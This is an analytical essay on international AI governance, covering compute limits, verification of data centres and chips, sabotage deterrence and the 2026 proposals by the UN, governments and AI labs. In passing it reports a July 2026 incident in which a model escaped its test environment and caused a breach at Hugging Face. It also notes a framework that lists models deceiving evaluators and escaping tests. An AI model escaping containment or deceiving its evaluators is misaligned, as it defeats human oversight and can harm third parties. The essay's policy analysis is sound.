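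The alternatives to compute limits also have problems. A model's design is hard to express as a number, and there is no standard measure of training data quality. A model's abilities matter most, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. Defenders of compute limits therefore treat them as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely, and they expect to revise the limits often. This works for the IAIO and the conditional treaty, which follow the threshold with licensing or audits, but less well for a ban, which relies on the threshold alone.

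### Research limits and open science

The 2025 draft restricts research that would make its compute limits obsolete. Its drafters call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue that without them, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and export rules hindered private work on encryption until 1996. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, voluntarily agreed to avoid some dangerous genetic experiments. But AI research is already public and widely understood. The draft's commentary estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while tens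 of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A rule that a state could enforce on the companies' researchers would be almost impossible to enforce on the tens of millions.

A government could also use lists of researchers, compulsory interviews and publication bans against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom much more. That reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to come soon.

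The restrictions would also be hardest to check where they matter most, in small research projects. A large secret project would need many chips and employees, so someone would probably notice it. A few people looking for a different approach to AI could work on ordinary computers, and the draft's commentary acknowledges that they would be hard to find.

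## How compliance could be checked and enforced

A treaty on AI would restrain a rival only if each government could tell whether the other was keeping it. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science council and was his AI czar until May 2026, says Washington could not tell whether China was complying. In September 2026 he contrasted China with the Soviet Union, whose nuclear promises the United States could check. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused.

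Distrust alone does not rule out a deal. Washington did not trust Moscow either, but it signed treaties because it could count Soviet missiles. Sacks's objection therefore depends on his doubt that compliance can be verified, which some people who want a deal share. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into an emergency agreement. But he says in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today.

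Whether a government can check a promise depends on what the promise covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into finding undeclared data centres, checking what declared ones do, and tracking new chips so that none end up outside the system. A state can cheat if it can defeat any one of these checks.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and operators can hardly hide the equipment that removes it, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so analysts can pick out such a site on satellite images without anyone's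 permission. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The estimate that analysts can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one such study can show that detection is possible at this size, but not how small a site analysts could find with more effort. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The estimate also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents,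 although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

Most public tracking of data centres starts with a tip. Epoch AI, a research group, read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. It then searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana, according to its *Methodology*. A government with a secret project would try to prevent such reports. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest sites accounts for only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

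Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But between 335 and 1,325 known data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would get a list of sites to visit, and they would need the cooperation of the country's utilities to get it.

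Employees may be a better source. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret data centre has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. With 50 it is 39 percent. The real figures are unknown, and a state would choose loyal staff and watch them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

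Detection can deter cheating even if it is uncertain. But a state that doubts its rival's intentions also needs to learn of a violation in time to respond.

### How much warning a search would give

The time available depends on how fast a secret site could train a model. During training an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, less than half its peak speed. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would therefore perform

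10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day,

and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days. If a rival's intelligence service found the site after 90 days, the run would be less than a third complete. Other states would have 200 days to demand an inspection, press for a halt or restart their own programmes.

Better algorithms shorten the time a hidden site would need to train a model of a given capability. The table shows how many days it would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if the compute required keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

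| Hidden H100-equivalents | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 960 | 320 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 96 | 32 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

After two years, a 90-day search would find the 10,000-chip site long after it had finished the job. After three years, a site with 1,000 chips, probably too small for satellite analysts to recognise, could do the same job in less than four months. If the accused state could delay inspectors for five days, as the Chemical Weapons Convention in effect allows, the delay would cover almost half of the 11 days that the larger site would need by then. The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under an agreement, which a ban on research might prevent. It does not account for better chips, which would shorten the times further.

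A violator could also spread one training run over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect secret projects to do this as the methods improve, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cautions that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information about the violation but no advance warning.

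### Keeping account of chips

Because hidden buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on the chips that go into them. Few companies can make the necessary parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. If no new chip went missing, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

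That first search would be hard. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could identify most of these owners but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

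American export controls show how slowly investigators work without a registry. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A secret training run could have finished in that time. The Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported chips, has passed a House committee, and the Senate has put a version into its annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

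A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so existing chips would probably need stronger protection against tampering.

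Tracking also worries China, which buys the chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces Chinese suspicion of Western verification tools to a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' suggestion to track Nvidia's chips and disable them remotely. Beijing might more readily accept an international registry if Chinese inspectors helped run it, but China would then have to open its own chip factories to foreign inspectors.

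### Checking what declared data centres do

Inspectors could start work at declared data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed, but they would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In compute accounting, the operator lists every job the chips have run, and inspectors check whether those jobs account for all of the site's computing capacity. If they don't, the operator may have used the remaining capacity for undeclared work.

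A treaty that sets a lower limit on training compute needs much more accurate accounts of how chips are used. Suppose that a data centre with 10,000 H100s cannot account for 5 percent of its computing, which is equivalent to 500 chips. Those chips would need about 16 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only 58 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the 2025 draft treaty bans training.

Inspectors could check the operator's list in several ways. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed.

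| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning samples | Inspectors repeat part of a declared job and compare the results | Start-ups are building tools | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Slower connections | Small groups of chips can exchange little data with each other, which hampers training but still lets them answer users | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Better methods of distributed training could get round it |
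| Power and network patterns | Software infers the kind of work from electricity use and data traffic | 95 percent accurate at telling AI training from other work when operators cooperate | No systematic tests against operators who disguise their work |
| Counters built into chips | The chip measures how much computing it has done and can stop at a limit | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to become widespread | Both sides must trust the chip's maker |

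Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari cites estimates that tamper-resistant counters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034 if companies started now. Ansari warns that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers fail for different reasons. If a violation had a 50% chance of escaping each of three independent layers, it would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually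 be confident that large-scale AI work was following the rules. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until much more research is done.

Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors stationed permanently in a data centre could observe much of what a trustworthy chip would one day report automatically. So for large declared sites, lack of permission is a bigger obstacle than lack of technology. Sacks's objection is much stronger for undeclared sites.

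### Inspecting without learning secrets

Governments are reluctant to permit inspections because inspectors learn more than whether a treaty is being kept. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt and espionage a government would tolerate. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

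Engineers can limit how much inspectors learn. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that passes, which is a short code that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data and can monitor the line to the inspectors to check that nothing else is sent.

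Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random. For each one, the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would catch at least one false record 96 percent of the time, however much traffic the site handled. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret work inside the data centre, but would not stop the work itself. Guards would still have to stop people from leaving with the results, and undeclared sites would have no such device.

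Daley doubts that any such method can hide everything. Even a stream of narrow reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them again in ten years with better AI. Better monitoring tools can therefore make agreement harder, because a government that fears this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand deeper inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

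The claim "we can't verify" is thus partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Sacks is right that no current tool could assure Washington that China had no secret training runs. But governments could choose a promise that is easier to check. Daley considers an agreement under which each country would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could then continue training with less chance of a surprise. The agreement would appeal to Washington only if American leaders doubted that a temporary lead could become permanent, because a country that expected a decisive lead would lose by warning its rival.

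Some Chinese and Western researchers are working together on how to check compliance. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how goals such as safety could become specific claims that both countries can check, and how the countries could develop the tools jointly so that both would trust them. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need further testing.

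### Why research is harder to check than hardware

The 2025 draft treaty would ban some AI research as well as large training runs. Scher, who also worked on that draft, cites a study of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of the techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Eight H100s fit in a single server and cost about $250,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

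Researchers need more chips later, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most important show their full benefit only at scale. So even if inspectors missed a secret discovery, they might notice someone trying to use it. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of every training run on monitored clusters for methods that nobody has published or declared. This would not catch a cheat who also had a large secret data centre.

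People would still be the best source of information on secret research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could help advance frontier AI, few enough for a verification body to interview many of them. Scher also makes a speculative guess that a ban with prison sentences might cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Automation would make both the interviews and the ban less effective. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project could need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model, with no staff who might talk. Searching for hidden data centres would then matter even more.

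### Sanctions, chips and the return to racing

Detecting a violation is useful only if it leads to a penalty. Daley would start with small penalties, such as more frequent inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market, and increase them if the violation continued. Smaller states could face UN sanctions, but the United States and China could veto sanctions against themselves. If one of them broke the agreement, the most likely penalty is that the other would stop complying too. That would end the agreement, so a government may hesitate to do it over a small or doubtful breach.

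Refusing to sell chips would hurt a country that imports them, but Washington already denies China the most advanced ones, so it has little left to threaten. It would have more influence if it first sold more. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of today's blanket bans, and China would then have supplies to lose if it cheated. Threatening to cut off chips would hardly work against the United States, because the companies that could do so are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which depend on American protection.

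Denial is also slow, since it stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running. A violator with 10,000 chips already installed could finish the 290-day run without buying another. Engineers have proposed chips that need a fresh licence at regular intervals and stop working without one. These would make denial much faster, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's hospitals and banks. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any such step. Washington and Beijing would probably each demand a veto, and then neither could be punished this way.

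### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival about to build superintelligence has strong reasons to stop it, and AI projects are easy to damage. Each state therefore expects others to sabotage any attempt it makes, so none tries. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War expectation that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

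*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that such a standoff may come about by default. It describes how a state might begin with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat of such attacks might by itself make governments hold back.

This would answer part of Sacks's objection, because deterrence requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. But states would still need to find each other's data centres. Barnett and Scher say that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it, and a state cannot sabotage a site it has not found. Sabotage also has to succeed before the rival finishes training and copies the model, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state could retaliate after an attack. If algorithms improve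 as fast as the table assumes, a government might have a month or less to find a hidden project, judge its purpose and decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

Critics mainly worry about escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Supporters of deterrence can answer that a state would slow down long before that point because its rivals could start with milder measures, but this holds only while those measures still work.

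Threats of sabotage may also undermine inspection. A government that expects an attack has reason to hide and protect its data centres, but verification requires it to declare their locations. The fear of sabotage might instead persuade a government to admit inspectors, who could show rivals that it had no project worth attacking. The government would first have to believe that its rivals would not attack once they knew where the data centres were.

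## The proposals of 2026 from the United Nations, governments and AI companies

Governments have not agreed on any limit to frontier AI, so inspectors would have no limit to check. During 2026, UN officials, national leaders and the heads of AI companies suggested ways to change that. Some want a new international institution and others want common tests or a slower pace of development, but most would rely on states and companies to restrain themselves.

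### After the Global Digital Compact

Supporters of international supervision achieved little in 2024. That September, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which contained principles for AI but created no agency to apply them. The experts advising the UN had proposed measures such as an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing data and "a small AI Office" to assist with such work, according to the United Nations, but had not asked for an inspectorate.

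The Compact led to two new bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country take part in the discussion, and the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. Neither body can set rules or inspect laboratories. In September 2025, Secretary-General Guterres called the panel "the world's early warning system and evidence engine" in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. That same month, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments have not agreed on any.

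Events in the summer of 2026 made international supervision of AI more urgent. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users" (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). In July a model escaped its test environment, which led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017.

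### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement with three demands. The official text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has the expertise to evaluate AI. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which agreed duties begin to apply.

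The 22 leaders who signed at the launch were Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Türkiye. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, also signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. The next day, the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the total had reached 32 states and the Commission by late November (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

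The Call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it establishes no agency, sets no thresholds and creates no global testing regime. The Call demands mandatory testing from companies, but only governments can make testing compulsory. The signatories could do so for models sold in their own countries. Testing before release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model in that case escaped during testing.

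The institution that the leaders describe would go beyond sharing standards, but it might not carry out inspections. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only giving states the tools to check each other. The power to convene states is weaker still. Suppose the threshold were the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen, and a new American model passed it. The institution would call a meeting, and governments could compare test results and prepare their hospitals. Nothing in the Call would oblige the company to withhold the model, or the US government to make it do so. Someone would also have to tell the institution that the model had crossed the threshold.

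Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Such an agency would have little to inspect without the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

Two other leaders suggested different bodies, without including a design for either. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed one for "technology stability" that would help to set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). In a speech at the Élysée Palace, President Emmanuel Macron of France called for an international organisation to keep a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models.

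### The UN panel's brief and Guterres's deadline

The scientific panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the Call. The brief covers AI safety and the risk that humans lose control of AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres welcomed the Call and the brief, and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel depends on such help because companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and it cannot compel them to share it.

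On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists the intended contents as common safety measures, coordinated testing, minimum transparency, and independent evaluation of frontier models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to press states to meet the deadline.

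Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, which Guterres wants to be compatible, not identical. Overseers could therefore report that a government had fallen short, but they would have no agreed penalty to impose. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, though the UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend the summit.

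The framework could help poorer states even if the great powers ignore it. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cited from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean Creoles, so tests in English can miss dangers in those languages. Guterres has proposed a fund of about 3 billion dollars to help countries test models locally, but the summit's closing statement named no donors.

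Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted something firmer. She said that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that a government buying AI should be able to cut it off. A buyer can write that power into a contract. But a hacker abroad could attack the bank with a model Barbados had never bought, and Mottley would then need the laboratory's home country to enforce the claim for damages.

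The summit left out military AI, although Guterres warned there that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. He also repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Shortly before the summit, governments negotiating on such weapons in Geneva had extended their talks to 2028. The UN framework would therefore address unsafe development and criminal misuse but leave states free to use AI against each other.

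### OpenAI's plans

In May 2026 OpenAI suggested a US-led international body that would include China. At the G7 summit of leading industrial democracies in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyse risks impartially, according to Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

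OpenAI published a more detailed plan on the same day as the Call. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes a US-led effort to write technical standards for frontier models, with special attention to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI uses that term for AI systems that take on more of the work of developing their successors. Its standards could cover

- how to measure the share of research that AI does inside a company,
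- which automated research should trigger immediate human review,
- how to classify and report incidents on a common scale of severity.

The common scale matters most for rival governments, which cannot compare warnings if they define a serious incident differently. But OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI would have no legal duty to follow them unless the US government did so.

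OpenAI compared its plan with aviation, where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. Aviation standards are backed by the threat of losing market access. OpenAI's plan has no equivalent, so governments would have to create any penalty. The plan would build on safety institutes in ten countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya, but not China. For the United States and China to understand each other's reports, China would have to use the same severity scale.

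On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction.

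Perplexity is easy to calculate, and laboratories could compare it if they all used the same text. But developers can make a model much better at programming or hacking through later training that does not improve its prediction of ordinary text. A model could therefore stay within the limit while becoming more dangerous. The agreement would also bind only the laboratories that joined it, and each would face the same temptation as states in the game of restraint and racing.

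### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the most intrusive checks of any company leader. His September essay called for an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with an employee's access, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The evaluator would monitor models during training, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. The evaluator might notice an escape like the one in July, which a test just before release would miss.

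The checkpoints would bind American laboratories only if Congress or the government required them. China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States in some respects, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told the newspaper. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public must pass security assessments, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. A Chinese safety framework also lists the risk that models will deceive their evaluators, escape from tests or improve themselves. But that framework is only guidance, and no Chinese rule gives outside evaluators a lasting place inside a laboratory.

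Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Altman's support is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan of the same month, which ruled out compulsory review before release. He may want companies and governments to arrange a slowdown without licences, but that would be harder to enforce.

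### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron brought governments and companies into one declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety. About fifty people attended the meeting, including the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Signatories made different commitments depending on their role.

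Developers promised to publish their models' capabilities and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to build mechanisms for shutting them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Both groups agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository and to strengthen early warning of serious incidents. They would rely on an existing international network of institutes for measuring advanced AI to help with testing.

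OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and the evidence supports that criticism. Developers promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Shutdown mechanisms also cannot reach copies of open-weight models, such as those Mistral publishes, once other people have downloaded them.

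The Paris Call is the only one of these proposals in which companies and governments made promises together. Two weeks later, in a message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the European Union adopted that condition, a company that broke its promises could lose its European customers, who would in turn lose access to its models.

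### Washington's refusal

President Trump argues that efforts to regulate AI would help China. "We are leading China, and all others," he wrote in September, according to the Associated Press. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that two days before the Call he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Støre said he heard Trump saying that only beating China matters.

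Trump's argument is strongest against a slowdown confined to American companies, which would give Chinese developers time to catch up. It is weaker against incident reports and outside tests, which need not delay a model by much. His own government treated frontier models as a risk in June, when it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Macron called it a "good thing" that officials recognised the danger, but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist".

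The Trump administration prefers a domestic arrangement. In September, Trump and a group of executives signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but they don't have to notify regulators or meet reporting deadlines, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains. No federal law requires them to report dangerous incidents. The main US testing agency has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, compared with nearly 90 million for its British counterpart, although American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies released one. Washington would therefore have trouble giving an international body information that it does not collect itself.

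### Containment and the frozen gap

China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's call for a slowdown as a Cold War playbook. Chinese critics argue that a slowdown binding both countries would stop the race while the United States is still ahead. They can point to Amodei's own essay, which pairs the slowdown with tighter chip controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

Chinese leaders may also see less need to slow down. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies and officials think runaway self-improvement is still far off, partly because they have less computing power. They worry more about political instability, deepfakes and chatbots that make users dependent. If Chan is right, removing the chip controls would make a slowdown look fairer to Beijing but would not convince it that one is needed.

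The accusation that the proposals are meant to contain China fits those from companies better than it fits the Call. Norway and Finland have no lead over China in AI to protect, and their Call does not ask anyone to stop research. China had not signed it at the launch, so Beijing may dislike outside supervision for reasons other than containment.

Indians who worry about a slowdown also object that it would freeze the gap between countries that have frontier models and those still trying to build them. The leaders who signed the Call promised stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits, but they could keep that promise while leaving the gap as it is. India, which did not sign, would gain more from a promise of computing power or a seat in the body that sets the thresholds.

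### Rules written by the companies

Companies that ask for rules can shape them. A standard based on the tests OpenAI and Anthropic already run would cost them little and might burden a smaller competitor. An international slowdown would also protect American companies from cheaper Chinese models, which The Brussels Times says now account for most usage on the OpenRouter service. Its commentator accepts that the safety concerns are real but sees a commercial divide between the executives who support a slowdown and those who oppose it.

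A proposal can serve a company's commercial interest and still be right. Huang's opposition also has a commercial explanation, since Nvidia sells chips to developers. A better test is whether a company accepts duties it cannot later drop. By that test, Amodei's evaluators, if a law required them, would burden Anthropic more than OpenAI's optional standards would burden OpenAI.

The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks the search for a treaty is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Negotiating a global agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could now enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement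 could reach the American companies, but it would do little about a Chinese developer without customers or staff in the West, or about a government's own project.

### Who has the power and the motive to act

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has observed that proposals for governing AI rarely specify who has both the power and the motive to carry them out, and the same is true of the 2026 proposals.

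| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would have to act | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Nobody yet | UN members, by designing an institution | None |
| Guterres's framework | No state legally | UN members, within a year | None announced |
| OpenAI's standards | Companies in countries that adopt them | Governments, led by Washington | Whatever national law provides |
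| Amodei's evaluators and checkpoints | Frontier laboratories | Washington, and Beijing for a worldwide slowdown | Would depend on the law |
| OpenAI's limits on ability | Laboratories that agree | The leading laboratories | None announced |
| Paris Call | Signatories, politically | The governments and companies that signed | None, unless states restrict market access |

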